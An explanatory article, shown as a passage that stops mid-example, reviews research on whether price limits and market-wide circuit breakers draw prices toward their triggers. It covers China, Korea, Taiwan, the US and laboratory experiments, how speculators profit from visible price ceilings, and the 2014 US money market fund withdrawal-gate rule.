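Researchers disagree about what happens near the daily limits on Chinese shares, which are much like those in Taiwan and Korea. Wan and colleagues measured how long each share took to cross every half-point step between a 5% and a 10% move. Prices generally slowed as they neared the limit, but when they rose during bull markets, their speed hardly changed until the share was up 9%.

This method avoids the distortion in the coin example. If prices moved purely by chance, each half-point step would take about the same time on average, including the last. The method doesn't adjust for time of day, though, and trading is usually busiest just after the open and before the close. A share that climbs through the morning may slow down because the whole market does. That cannot be the full explanation, because about two thirds of the floor hits came in the afternoon, and those falls slowed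 as well.

Wan and colleagues found less support for a cooling-off effect in the last hundred trades before each limit hit. Trades that pushed the price toward the limit grew larger until about four trades before the end, and so did the price change per trade. Both then shrank just before the final, unusually large trade. Most of this run-up looks like acceleration, followed by a brief pause. They attributed the pause to people taking profits or looking for bargains, and called their finding on speed preliminary.

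In their follow-up, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018) ran a separate logit regression for each of 85,725 cases in which a share hit its limit. In nearly three quarters of these cases, a price move toward the limit made another move in that direction less likely. They interpreted this as a cooling-off effect and reported the same for shares with a 5% limit.

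The reading is doubtful, because prices tend to reverse from one trade to the next at any distance from a limit. Trades alternate between the best buying price and the slightly higher best selling price, so an uptick often comes before a downtick. A cooling-off effect should make these reversals stronger near the limit, but in the 2018 study they were about as strong there as elsewhere. On ceiling days in bull markets, a 0.1% rise cut the odds of another rise by 22.6%, both on average over the whole climb and once the share was up 9%. In the other three groups, which cover bear markets and floor hits, the two figures differ by less than one percentage point. The regressions show little sign of either attraction or cooling.

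Two other Chinese studies, both cited in *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017), found a pull at the ceiling but got different results at the floor. Li and Geng (2012) found little or no pull there, while Zhang and Zhu (2014) found a cooling-off effect.

On 24 August 2020, the Shenzhen exchange widened the daily price limit from 10% to 20% on ChiNext, its board for young, fast-growing companies. *Effectiveness of price limits* (Qi, 2023) compared February–July 2020 with October 2020–March 2021. If the old limit had been pulling prices toward 10%, moves of that size should have become rarer after the change.

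| Daily closes | Before, at the 10% limit | After, beyond 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | 1,537 | 942 |
| Falls | 1,042 | 329 |

They did become rarer, but this is weak evidence of a magnet effect. The first period included the early months of the pandemic, when large falls were widespread. A share that hits a ceiling also often stays there until the close, while a share with room to rise further can touch 10% and drop back by the end of the day. Qi compared the proportion of large price changes before and after the reform and found no evidence of a magnet effect.

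Qi did find that the old floor postponed losses. Shares that closed at the 10% floor lost a further 3.4% on average the next day, after adjusting for market movements. Under the new rule, shares that had fallen by more than 10% lost only 0.7% the next day. Holders therefore had good reason to sell before a share reached the old floor, even though Qi's test did not detect a rush. His data have only one price change per share per day, so a rush of about twenty minutes, such as the one in Korea, could easily go undetected.

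### Individuals and institutions

Who is trading may matter as much as the price limit itself. In *Are Magnet Effects Caused by Uninformed Traders?*, Wong, Chang and Tu (2009) used Taiwanese data that separate individual investors from institutions such as funds. Volume and volatility rose as prices approached a limit. They traced the effect to individuals without special information about the company, and found no significant effect when institutions accounted for most of the trading.

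The comparison helps with the problem of momentum, since all these stocks faced the same limit. If the limit pulled prices mechanically, it should have done so no matter who was trading. But the two groups may trade different shares. Institutions tend to prefer large companies, whose shares are easier to sell quickly, and a holder who can sell quickly has less need to start selling early.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. Wan and colleagues cite a study of the Tehran exchange in which institutions contributed more to the effect than other investors did. Wan and colleagues themselves think institutions and professional individuals calm Chinese prices near the limits, but they inferred who was trading from order size. Their regressions also fit this view poorly, because the price was more likely to keep moving toward the limit after an aggressive order of the kind they attribute to these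 investors.

Curran (2022) found that the pull toward price limits in Chinese shares grew after a trading link with Hong Kong opened the Shanghai market to more outside investors. Some large investors in China also push shares up to the ceiling on purpose, according to VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, so institutions do not steady prices everywhere. The Taiwanese result is best read as evidence about investors who fear being shut out of trading and have few other ways to protect themselves.

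### When the effect appears

Sifat and Mohamad compiled a table of 33 studies on price limits and trading halts. Of these, 21 report a magnet effect and 12 do not. The tally gives little guidance because, as they point out, most of the studies cannot show what the price would have done without the safeguard.

The results make more sense when sorted by what a trader loses if the limit blocks a trade. In Korea, 66% of shares that hit the ceiling were still there at the close, so a buyer who was too late usually had to wait until the next day. Spanish traders waited minutes, and holders of Treasury futures could trade the bonds instead. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers* (2020), which covers China's market collapse in January 2016, fits this pattern. It reports that the price ceiling's pull on a small group of shares became six times stronger, by one measure, when the whole market was within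 three percentage points of a halt.

The effect also shows up more reliably at upper price limits than at lower ones. Where short selling is difficult, this is easy to explain, because anyone with cash can buy into a rise but only people who already own the shares can sell into a fall.

China is the hardest case for this account. Its limits can keep people from trading until the next day, just as Korea's did, but the results conflict. One possible reason is a rule against selling shares on the day of purchase, which stops a trader from buying late in a rise and selling at the ceiling that afternoon. Differences in method are at least as likely to be the reason, since some of the Chinese studies measure trades and others measure daily closing prices.

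The Korean comparison gives the clearest idea of how much a limit adds. Acceleration toward 12%, where there was no limit, was 55% as strong as acceleration toward the actual limit at 15%. If that is a fair guide, more than half of the acceleration before a 15% upper limit would have happened without it, and attributing all of it to the limit would overstate the limit's effect by roughly a factor of two.

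## Do traders rush for the exit before a trading halt?

Market-wide circuit breakers take effect far less often than daily price limits. The American one halted trading on one day between 1988 and the end of 2019, then on four days in March 2020. China's halted trading on two days in January 2016 before regulators withdrew it.

Those seven days are hard to learn from, because people were already selling on bad news or out of fear, and we can't see how the same days would have gone without the breaker. But the theory makes one useful prediction, that traders should hurry more to escape a closure for the rest of the day than a pause of a few minutes. The American rules of 1997 and the Chinese rules of 2016 included both kinds of halt, and on all three days they were triggered, the market hit the brief halt and then the closure.

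### 27 October 1997

The first American circuit breaker halted trading when the Dow fell 250 or 400 points, which were falls of about 12% and 19% when the exchanges adopted it in 1988. The Dow then rose so much that by July 1996 the same triggers meant falls of only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, but the index kept climbing, and by October a 350-point fall was again only about 4.5%.

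On 27 October the Dow reached that level at 2:36 p.m. and trading stopped for 30 minutes. It resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index was down 550 points. That triggered a one-hour halt, which ended the day's trading half an hour early. The Dow closed down 7.2%.

Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, examined the afternoon for the Senate and found no clear magnet effect before the 30-minute halt. At 1:59 the Dow came within seven points of the trigger, then recovered about 70 points in eleven minutes. When it fell again, the steepest one-minute drop came about twenty minutes before the halt, and trading volume did not rise noticeably.

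The fall after the reopening was much faster. The staff compared that day with 23 October, when prices moved in a similar but milder way. They measured trading costs by the effective spread, which is twice the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices.

| Period | Fall in S&P 500 shares per minute, 27 October | Effective spread, 27 October | Effective spread, 23 October |
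|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 to 1:03 | 0.01% | 10.6 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 1:03 to 2:35 | 0.03% | 12.9 cents | 8.9 cents |
| 3:06 to 3:30 | 0.10% | 18.1 cents | 9.7 cents |

The staff concluded that fear of an early close may have sped up the fall in the last 25 minutes, but they would not draw a firmer conclusion from one event. The timing also gave them some reason for doubt, because the fall was steepest at about 3:12, 3:14, 3:24 and 3:25 and eased just before 3:30, when any pull toward the trigger should have been strongest.

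The regulators had been pressing the exchanges to raise the triggers since 1996, and their staff called the 30-minute halt unnecessary. Evidence that the 350-point trigger had caused a rush would have helped their case, so their failure to find any is fairly credible. Their suspicion about the early close deserves more caution. However, Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) also reported signs of a magnet effect in trading on the New York Stock Exchange that month, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*.

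In April 1998 the exchanges switched to triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%, recalculated every quarter so they could not shrink as the market rose. They also stopped applying the 10% halt after 2:30 p.m., so a fall of that size could no longer close the market early.

### 4 and 7 January 2016

China's circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. It tracked the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A move of 5% in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day.

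On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and in less than seven minutes the index was down 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the index fell 5% in the first twelve minutes of trading. It was down 7% at 9:58 a.m., about a minute after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule from the next day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues studied this period using second-by-second prices of futures on the CSI 300. They looked for three signs of a rush as the index approached a trigger:

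- the next price change becoming more likely to be a fall,
- volatility rising,
- and jumps, abrupt moves too large to be part of the market's ordinary swings, becoming more frequent.

As the index neared the level that would trigger a halt, the probability of a further fall stayed about the same, and so did volatility excluding jumps. But jumps, especially downward ones, became significantly more likely, even after controlling for liquidity, volatility and the previous price change. In a period without a breaker, when the index moved far enough that one would have tripped, distance from the would-be trigger had no significant effect on jumps.

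They traced the jumps to a mismatch between hurried and patient traders. Near a halt, more people wanted to trade immediately, but the quantity waiting in the order book did not increase. Urgent sell orders therefore used up the highest offers to buy and filled at much lower prices. Prices can jump this way without falling steadily faster, so a researcher who looked only at average speed would miss the jumps.

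One of the four economists worked at the Shenzhen exchange's research institute, but the result doesn't make the exchanges look good. The small amount of data is a bigger problem, since the breaker was in effect for only four days and halted trading on two of them. The comparison also relies on the economists' statement that no major economic news arrived on those days. If any did, it may have caused some of the jumps.

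Another group of researchers defended the breaker using minute-by-minute index prices from 2015, the year before it began. The CSI 300 was up or down more than 5% in 33 separate spells, about 3% of trading time in total. Once past 5%, the index showed no tendency to continue toward 7%. The researchers took this as evidence against a magnet effect.

But the breaker did not exist in 2015, so these figures show how the market behaved when traders had no halt to fear. They support the critics, because a 5% fall did not normally lead to a 7% fall in 2015, but it did both times in January 2016, within minutes of trading resuming. Two cases are still too few to show that the breaker was the reason.

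### March 2020

The current American triggers were in force by the time of the pandemic, when the index reached the 7% trigger on four days. The 13% and 20% triggers have never been activated.

| Date in 2020 | Trading stopped | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.01% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.58% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.18% | 12% |
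| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.83% | 5.2% |

Three of these halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, so there was hardly any time for a rush to sell. Overnight news had already pushed stock futures down to their own price limit, and share prices were catching up. On 16 March the index had fallen 7% one second after the opening, before most of its stocks had begun trading. The exception was 18 March, when the market rose at first, began falling at about 10:45 and took more than two hours to reach the trigger.

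In its March 2021 report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the MWCB Working Group found no support for a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. Its members came from the exchanges, which run the halts, and the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Morgan Stanley and other large firms. The group recommended making the existing rules permanent.

The group argued that prices had settled at levels unrelated to the triggers. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching the 7% trigger. On 16 March it fell 12.18% and turned back before reaching the 13% trigger. On the other three days it fell further after the halt.

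A magnet effect would make prices approach a trigger faster, but it wouldn't make them stop there, so a further fall after a halt doesn't show whether the effect was present before it. The two near misses are better evidence against the effect, though they could also have happened if it were weak. The group reached no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which would close the market for the day, because it had no data.

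Its evidence from 18 March is more useful. In the few minutes before the halt, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to its January level for most groups of shares. One would expect a lower number if sellers were using up the buy orders. Quoted prices moved more than usual in the last five minutes, but either a rush to sell before the halt or a reaction to bad news could explain that.

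In 2016 an advisory subcommittee worried that China's circuit breaker had drawn prices toward its trigger, and suggested raising the American trigger from 7% back to 10%. The group reported that the only person who served on both the subcommittee and the group agreed, after seeing the March 2020 data, that the change was unnecessary.

According to *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the four halts. This is closer to a cooling-off effect. Researchers at the federation, which is the exchanges' trade body, compared companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 with others just outside it and found no significant difference between the two groups. Three of the halts came soon after the market opened, which may be why traders held back.

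The Federation also reported that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts. But *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and spreads rose immediately after the market reopened, although trading volume also rose and people bought the shares that had fallen most. So a halt can bring in buyers without calming the first minutes of trading.

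Hui Chen told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared the trigger, and that he thought the market would probably have coped without the halts. The exchanges believe the halts helped to calm the market. Both views are consistent with traders not having rushed to exit.

### Days on which no halt came

Trading halts are rare, so Chen and his co-authors studied days when the market only moved closer to one. They used individual trades in the most popular S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020 to calculate how far the market was from its nearest trigger at each moment. Vereckey reports that as the market approached the trigger, volatility and trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely than large rises. Volatility also rose faster the closer the market came.

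All of this matches the model, but falling markets tend to be volatile even when no halt is near. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell to about 9% below its previous close by 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Under the rules then, a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. did not stop trading, so the next trigger was at 20%. Traders had no reason to rush to sell before a 10% fall, yet prices fell faster than on any of the days when a halt followed a gradual fall.

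The 7% and 13% halts stop applying at 3:25 p.m., which makes it possible to separate fear of a halt from ordinary nervousness. An index that is down 6% is one percentage point from a halt at 3:20 but 14 points away at 3:30, when only the 20% halt still applies. If traders fear a halt, trading should be calmer at 3:30.

There are very few days on which to test this. By the Working Group's count, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days between the introduction of limit up-limit down and early 2021, all of them between 9 and 18 March 2020. Chen and colleagues' findings within a percentage point of a trigger must therefore come mostly from those days. Their evidence of rising volatility further from a trigger draws on many more days, but the model predicts a smaller effect there, which is harder to distinguish from normal market behaviour.

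Europe's interruptions of trading in single shares provide far more cases. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018), an academic study from Frankfurt, examined 3,271 interruptions on two large exchanges. As prices neared the trigger, trading gradually slowed and became less aggressive, and volatility fell. Before interruptions caused by a falling price, the price even began to reverse.

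Clapham found the same whether the exchange disclosed its triggers or kept them secret. If traders were rushing to beat a known trigger, they should have rushed more where they could calculate it. The slowdown at secret triggers also casts doubt on the idea that traders were holding back to avoid an interruption. More likely, the big orders that had moved the price were running out or meeting new buyers. (Experienced traders can probably estimate an undisclosed trigger, so the contrast may be weaker than it looks.)

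His result does not rule out a rush before a market-wide halt, because the interruptions he studied were brief and each affected only one share.

### Laboratory markets

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without a circuit breaker. For *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (1999), Ackert, Church and Jayaraman recruited 72 people, almost all master's students, to trade for real money in nine markets of eight traders each. The participants traded certificates that paid uncertain dividends, each with an expected value of $15 at the start. Each trading period lasted up to three minutes.

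Three of the markets had no breaker. In three others, a halt lasted 30 seconds, and in the last three it closed the market until the next period. A trade more than 5% from the expected price, such as one at $16, had a 50% chance of causing a halt, and a trade 10% or more away, such as one at $16.50, had a 90% chance. An experimenter drew a card to decide whether trading stopped.

The average market stayed open for 88 of a possible 180 seconds when a halt meant closure, and for 160 seconds when it meant a short break. After adjusting for this difference, Ackert and colleagues found more trading under the threat of closure than with a short halt or no circuit breaker. People hurried to trade, but prices strayed no further from the certificates' expected value.

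The adjustment for time leaves some doubt. If people trade fastest when a period begins, a market that closes halfway through will show more trades per second even if nobody is rushing to get out. But the difference between closure and a 30-second halt is consistent with the theory and with what the regulators suspected in 1997.

In these markets, two traders received better information than the rest partway through. In *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2002), there was instead a 50% chance in each period that two of the eight traders knew the dividend, and the others could not tell whether anyone did.

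When nobody had private information, the circuit breakers had no detectable effect on trading volume and did not stop prices from drifting away from the certificates' value. In the later periods, prices ended up further from that value in markets with 30-second halts than in the others. Ackert and colleagues suggest that a break gave people time to convince themselves that somebody else knew something. Supporters of circuit breakers expect pauses to have the opposite effect, though in this experiment a pause brought no new information about the dividend.

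Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, let news keep arriving during the halt. They based their game on Bernardo and Welch's description of a preemptive run. Four players each hold one asset and can sell it at any time. The first sale earns 8 points, and the next three earn 6, 4 and 2. If the hidden state is good, anyone still holding at the end of the round gets 20 points. If it is bad, the remaining holders have to sell at whatever prices are left. The two states are equally likely at the start, and every four seconds all the players see a hint about which one is true. Rounds lasted 32 seconds on average.

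Suppose a player thinks the chance of the bad state is p. If all four wait to the end, each can expect 20 in the good state and 5, the average of the four prices, in the bad one. Waiting is worth 20 − 15p, compared with 8 for selling first, so a player should sell once p passes 80%. A player who expects to be last in the queue would get only 2 in the bad state, so waiting is worth 20 − 18p and the player should sell once p passes about 67%. The first sale should therefore come when p is between 67% and 80%.

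Selling early never benefits the group. In the bad state, the four players receive a total of 20 points no matter when they sell, and in the good state, each early seller gives up at least 12 points.

Magnani and Munro ran the game with 80 students. In some sessions the hints were right 67.5% of the time, and in others only 53%. Some sessions had a circuit breaker, which froze the market for ten seconds if two players tried to sell within three seconds of each other. Players kept receiving hints during the freeze.

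Players sold earlier than the theory predicts, with or without a circuit breaker. Without one, the first sale came when the chance of the bad state was about 58% with good hints and 52% with poor ones, hardly more than at the start. Risk aversion would make players sell early, so it may explain part of the gap.

The breaker did not change how pessimistic players were when they made the first sale. When the hints were poor, though, players made that sale about three seconds earlier with a breaker, a sizeable change in a 32-second round. These findings are consistent because poor hints barely change anyone's beliefs in three seconds. When the hints were good, the breaker had no significant effect on timing. The evidence for the rush only just passes the usual statistical test, and a group of four in which two sales trigger a freeze is very different from a national stock market.

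The freeze helped players who learned something from it. With good hints, the breaker raised their earnings by 6.7 percentage points of the most they could have earned, because some of them found out in time that they had no need to sell. With poor hints, it lowered earnings by 5.6 points. That loss shrank to about 2.4 points in the second half of the sessions, too small to distinguish from chance, so practice may have removed some of the harm. Traders seldom get such practice with market-wide halts. In the United States, more than 22 years passed between the first day of halts and the second.

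## Who profits from a trigger that everyone can see?

Frightened sellers bring forward trades they already had in mind because a limit might block them later. Other traders buy only because the limit exists, then sell once they have made a profit. China's daily price ceilings are the best-documented case, because the exchanges record which account made each trade.

### Buying at the ceiling

Suppose good news justifies an 8% rise in a company's share price, from 20 yuan to 21.60, but nobody is sure of the figure. If the share closes at its 10% ceiling of 22, people who see the closing price may reasonably conclude that it would have gone higher without the limit, and some will offer more than 22 the next morning. Wealthy traders who expect this can buy until the share reaches 22, then sell to the newcomers the next day.

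In *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), Ting Chen, Gao and colleagues looked for this strategy in account records from the Shenzhen exchange. They point out that speculators can join in without conspiring, because they can all see when a share is up 7% by lunchtime. (Ting Chen is not the Hui Chen of the borrowing model.)

In the records, which run from 2012 to 2015, ordinary Shenzhen shares closed at the ceiling 21,005 times, or about 22 times a day, so traders had many chances to practice. The researchers grouped individuals by the average value of their shares in the previous year, so the grouping did not depend on how anyone traded near a limit.

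| Investor group (yuan held in shares) | Share of all trading | Day of the ceiling close | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 7.7% | Net sellers | Net buyers |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 23.5% | Net sellers | Net buyers |
| 500,000 to 5 million | 38.0% | Net sellers | Net buyers |
| 5 to 10 million | 7.5% | Little change | Little change |
| Over 10 million | 14.0% | Bought 0.69% of tradable shares | Sold 0.51% |
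| Institutions | 9.4% | Net buyers | Net buyers |

About 4,000 accounts trade a typical stock on a typical day, and only 44 of them belong to the wealthiest group. Those 44 accounts normally trade about 0.44% of a company's tradable shares in a day, so net purchases of 0.69% are large for them. In the study, 83.6% of large investors bought on the day the price hit its ceiling and sold the next day. *Do Daily Price Limits Stabilize Stock Markets?*, a summary from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, gives that figure as a percentage of those who had bought.

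Prices moved in the speculators' favour overnight. The next table compares the performance of Shanghai and Shenzhen shares with that of companies of similar size and valuation.

| Period after the close | Closed at the 10% ceiling | Closed up 9% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight | +2.44% | −0.51% |
| During the next day's trading | −0.30% | +0.10% |
| Second day | +0.45% | −0.29% |
| Days 3 to 5 | −0.05% | −0.28% |
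| Days 6 to 120 | −3.74% | −2.73% |

Shares that reached the ceiling opened well up the next morning, while shares that just missed it opened lower. The shares that reached it later fell, which Chen and colleagues treat as a sign that speculators had pushed the price too high. But shares that just missed the ceiling fell by nearly as much, so the ceiling's clearest effect is the overnight jump.

The later fall was larger when large investors had bought more. For an average-sized purchase, the study estimates a difference of 2.27 percentage points over 120 days, relative to ordinary days, when buying by the same investors tends to come before a rise. After accounting for that usual rise, the estimates imply that an average purchase at a ceiling went with a return about 1.3 points lower. These purchases did badly for anyone who kept the shares, even though the same investors usually choose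 well.

### The same shares under a tighter limit

Large investors might be selling to people who chase any fast-rising share, with or without a price limit. To check, Chen and colleagues studied 119 Shenzhen companies that received a "special treatment" label, a formal risk warning that at the time cut a share's daily price limit from 10% to 5%.

The exchange usually gave this label after two years of losses. Investors could see it coming by the end of January, when the company reported its latest quarter, but the label and the tighter limit arrived only in March or April. The share still traded under the 10% limit for those two or three months, although investors already knew about the company's trouble. The label therefore tightened the limit but gave them almost no new information.

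Before the change, when one of these shares rose more than 5% in a day, large investors bought 0.11% of the tradable shares and a little more the next day. After the change, when a share reached its new 5% ceiling, they bought 0.15% and sold 0.05% the next day. The share also opened 1.6 points higher the next morning than after a rise of more than 5% under the old limit, and later fell further.

This is evidence that the limit caused the selling, because the companies and their prospects were the same, and the large investors began selling the day after a 5% rise only once 5% had become the limit. If they had merely been selling to trend followers, a 5% rise should have worked just as well under the old limit.

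Some of the other results would follow from any tighter limit, even if nobody exploited it. News worth 9% moves a share 9% in one day under a 10% limit, but 5% on the first day and about 4% on the second under a 5% limit. The share therefore opens higher on the second morning even without speculators. Splitting a rise this way can also turn one day with a gain above 4% into two, and Chen and colleagues count an increase in such days as a sign of harm.

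The label may also have changed who owned the shares, since some institutions may not hold companies with a risk warning. The study adjusts for the number of days before or after the label, but this cannot correct for new owners who respond differently to a sharp rise. Large investors also sold only a third of what they had bought in labelled shares, compared with about three quarters in ordinary shares.

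Too few companies lost the label between 2012 and 2015 for the researchers to run the test in reverse. China's return to a 10% limit for these shares in July 2026 makes a reverse test possible. If the tight ceiling caused the next-day selling, large investors should now do less of it after a 5% rise.

### Pushing the price or waiting for it

Chen and colleagues argue that large investors' buying explains the magnet effect at price ceilings. Their daily totals cannot show this, because they do not distinguish someone who buys at 21 and drives the price up from someone who waits and buys at 22.

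Seasholes and Wu (2007), in *Predictable behavior, profits, and attention*, examined 2,442 cases in which a Shanghai share hit its price ceiling between January 2001 and July 2003. Following a newspaper report about a group of traders in Ningbo, they identified ten accounts that bought at the ceiling and sold the next day. These accounts placed less than 5% of the day's orders before the share reached its ceiling, and 58% of their buy orders in the five minutes after. Their orders may have helped keep the price at the ceiling until the close, but they did little to get it there. The strategy can therefore be profitable without adding to any acceleration toward the ceiling.

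Seasholes and Wu then looked for other accounts that traded this way. They counted those that had bought shares on a ceiling day and sold the same number the next day at least five times, and had put at least 100,000 yuan into such a trade. They found 7,878 accounts, of which the 173 most active did half the trading. On average, these "smart traders" made 1.16% overnight, or 0.71% after taxes and fees. They lost money on about a quarter of the days. The average may overstate the strategy's returns, because the sample excludes anyone who tried it twice, lost money and gave up.

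The profit came from two groups of individual investors. Those who sold on the day the price hit its upper limit missed a further rise of 1.46%. Many probably wanted to secure a gain and may not have realised that the limit was holding the price down. Those who bought the next day lost 0.88% over the following five days.

Many of these buyers were new to the share. After the close, Chinese television programmes discussed the shares that had hit their limits. Seasholes and Wu had fuller records for investors in Ningbo. There, 66% of purchases on the day after a share hit its ceiling came from people buying that share for the first time, compared with 48% normally. The figure was 73% when five or fewer shares had hit their ceilings on the same day.

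When more than 100 shares hit their ceilings on the same day, individuals bought and sold in roughly equal amounts the next day, presumably because no single share stood out. Smart traders seem to have anticipated this, putting a net 9.1 million yuan into each share when five or fewer hit their ceilings, but only 0.8 million when more than 100 did.

### What regulators have done

Chinese regulators treat pushing a share up to its daily price limit in order to sell it as market manipulation. Yicai Global's *CSRC Fines Chinese Investor USD8 Million for Manipulating Stocks at 15 Firms* describes how Liao Guopei used 28 accounts to trade shares in 15 companies between 2014 and 2016. In October 2015 he drove one company's shares to the limit on a day when the Shenzhen index fell 5.87%. He sold to the investors who rushed in the next day and made 8.15 million yuan. The China Securities Regulatory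 Commission (CSRC) confiscated his total profit of 18.8 million yuan and fined him 54.33 million. A news summary from GMT8 Press lists a penalty for manipulation at the daily limit among the commission's cases for 2025.

Exchanges also watch for the practice as it happens. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's monitoring rules for its technology board, the STAR Market, list types of abnormal trading, including false orders, pushing a price up or down, and holding a price at its daily limit. Under the exchange's investor guide, a trader who trades at least 300,000 shares or 3 million yuan in the closing auction is pushing the price if that is at least 30% of the auction's trading and the price moves at least 3%.

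These figures are also a trigger that everyone can see, so a careful manipulator could stop at 29% of the auction. The rules leave the exchange some discretion, whether for this reason or others, and its staff also weigh the company's news, the speed of the orders and the state of the market.

Liao alone controlled many accounts, and the commission could build its case on proving that control. Strangers who all react to the same rising share are much harder to prosecute, and those who buy only once the price reaches the ceiling look like ordinary customers.

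### Traders who stay short of the trigger

Some traders profit more by keeping a safeguard from taking effect. Subrahmanyam (1997), in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, modelled traders with private information about a share in a market that closes under a fixed rule. A large order could move the price enough to close the market before they finished trading, so they trade less to make a closure less likely.

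When informed traders switch to small orders, small investors pay for it. A market maker normally charges more for large orders because they are more likely to come from informed traders. After the switch, he has to charge more for small orders too. Suppose 2% of small buyers know that a share is worth 1 yuan more than its price. The market maker has to add 0.02 yuan to his selling price to break even. If the share of informed buyers rises to 10%, he has to add 0.10 yuan, and every small buyer pays it. Subrahmanyam found that a partly random halting rule reduces the problem, because informed traders can no longer tell how much they can trade without triggering a halt.

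*The Effects of Price Limits on Informed Trading and Market Efficiency* (Hsieh and Ma, 2008) extended the model to price limits, with three order sizes and two rounds of trading. The informed trader's choice depends on how long her information will stay private. If she knows about a takeover that will become public tonight, she buys as much as the limit allows. If the news is likely to stay private until tomorrow, she may place a small order today and a large one after the price range has moved up, which widens spreads and raises volatility in the second round. Both papers are theoretical, and neither shows how often real traders behave this way.

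### When a trigger is worth exploiting

Traders can exploit a trigger only if they know or can estimate where it is. The safeguard must also restrict other people, as a price ceiling does when it stops eager buyers from outbidding whoever is first in the queue.

The exploiter must also be able to predict what happens after the trigger and trade on it. Shares that closed at the 10% floor lost a further 1.13% overnight on average, so selling them short at the floor would usually have been profitable. But short selling in China was difficult and expensive, and at the end of 2015 short positions in Shenzhen were less than 0.005% of tradable shares. Large investors sold on the day shares hit the floor and again the next day, with no sign of reversing their trades as they did at the ceiling.

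Finally, pushing the price to the trigger has to cost less than the expected gain. Suppose a speculator buys at 22 yuan in the afternoon and the wider market is flat overnight. Based on the averages in the table, if the share closes at the ceiling, it opens at about 22.54 and she gains 0.54 yuan. If it slips back to close at 21.80, it opens at about 21.69 and she loses 0.31. If taxes and fees come to 0.10 yuan a share, she needs a nearly even chance of the share closing at the ceiling to break even.

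A wealthy trader can improve those odds by buying all the shares others offer at 22, which is affordable in a small company with few sellers. The same money would hardly move an index of 500 large companies, so a speculator who wants to profit from a market-wide halt has to wait for the market to fall by itself.

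## What happened when money market funds were allowed to pause withdrawals?

A trigger for pausing withdrawals can do harm even when nobody tries to exploit it. From October 2016, a rule let many American money market funds pause withdrawals when their ready cash ran low. Investors rushed out of those funds in March 2020, and the regulator repealed the rule in 2023.

A money market fund pools its investors' cash and lends it for short periods to governments, banks and companies. Investors can withdraw their money any day, so many companies use these funds much like bank accounts, although the funds have no deposit insurance.

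### The rule of 2014

Prime money market funds lend to banks and companies, and they cannot easily sell those loans before they fall due. In September 2008 one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, wrote off money it had lent to the failed bank Lehman Brothers and could no longer pay a full dollar a share. Investors pulled more than $300 billion out of prime funds within days (Cipriani and La Spada, 2020, *Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs*), and the Federal Reserve had to step in.

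The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the funds, responded in 2010 by requiring them to keep at least 30% of their money in weekly liquid assets, meaning cash, US government debt and other loans that turn into cash within a week. In July 2014 it adopted a rule allowing a prime fund that fell below 30% to close withdrawals for up to ten business days in any 90-day period (a "gate") or charge a fee of up to 2% on them. A prime fund that fell below 10% had to charge a 1% fee unless its board decided otherwise.

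At 30%, a fund could impose a gate only if its board judged that closing was in the fund's interest. The trigger was public, and each fund posted its percentage on its website every day. According to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023), which repealed the rule, the commission had wanted a "cooling off" period that would temper a short panic and keep cash in the fund.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the 2014 rule. One of them, Kara Stein, warned that as a gate became more likely, investors would "have a strong incentive to rush to redeem ahead of others".

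Many investors left before any crisis. In 2016, when the rule took effect, more than $1 trillion moved out of prime funds, and a similar amount went into funds that lend only to the government. Investors left partly because prime funds could now pause withdrawals and partly because the same reform made prime funds for institutions, such as companies and pension schemes, give up their fixed price of a dollar a share.

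### A warning from economists

Three months before the vote, four economists, three of them at the Federal Reserve, published a model of what a gate might do (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014, *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*). An old idea in banking theory is that if depositors know a bank will stop paying when its cash runs out, rather than sell its loans at a loss, those who don't need their money have less reason to run. The model examines what happens when some investors hear early that the loans themselves may be in trouble.

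A small example shows the logic of the paper's algebra. A fund has 100 investors, who each put in a dollar. Twenty of them will need their money on the first date, forty on the second and forty on the third. The other eighty don't learn which group they are in until the second date. The fund keeps $60 in cash for the first two groups and lends $40, which will pay $1.01 per dollar on the third date. If it sells the loans early, it gets 90 cents per dollar.

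On the first date, twenty of the eighty hear that the loans might pay only 95 cents. They learn for certain whether this is true on the second date.

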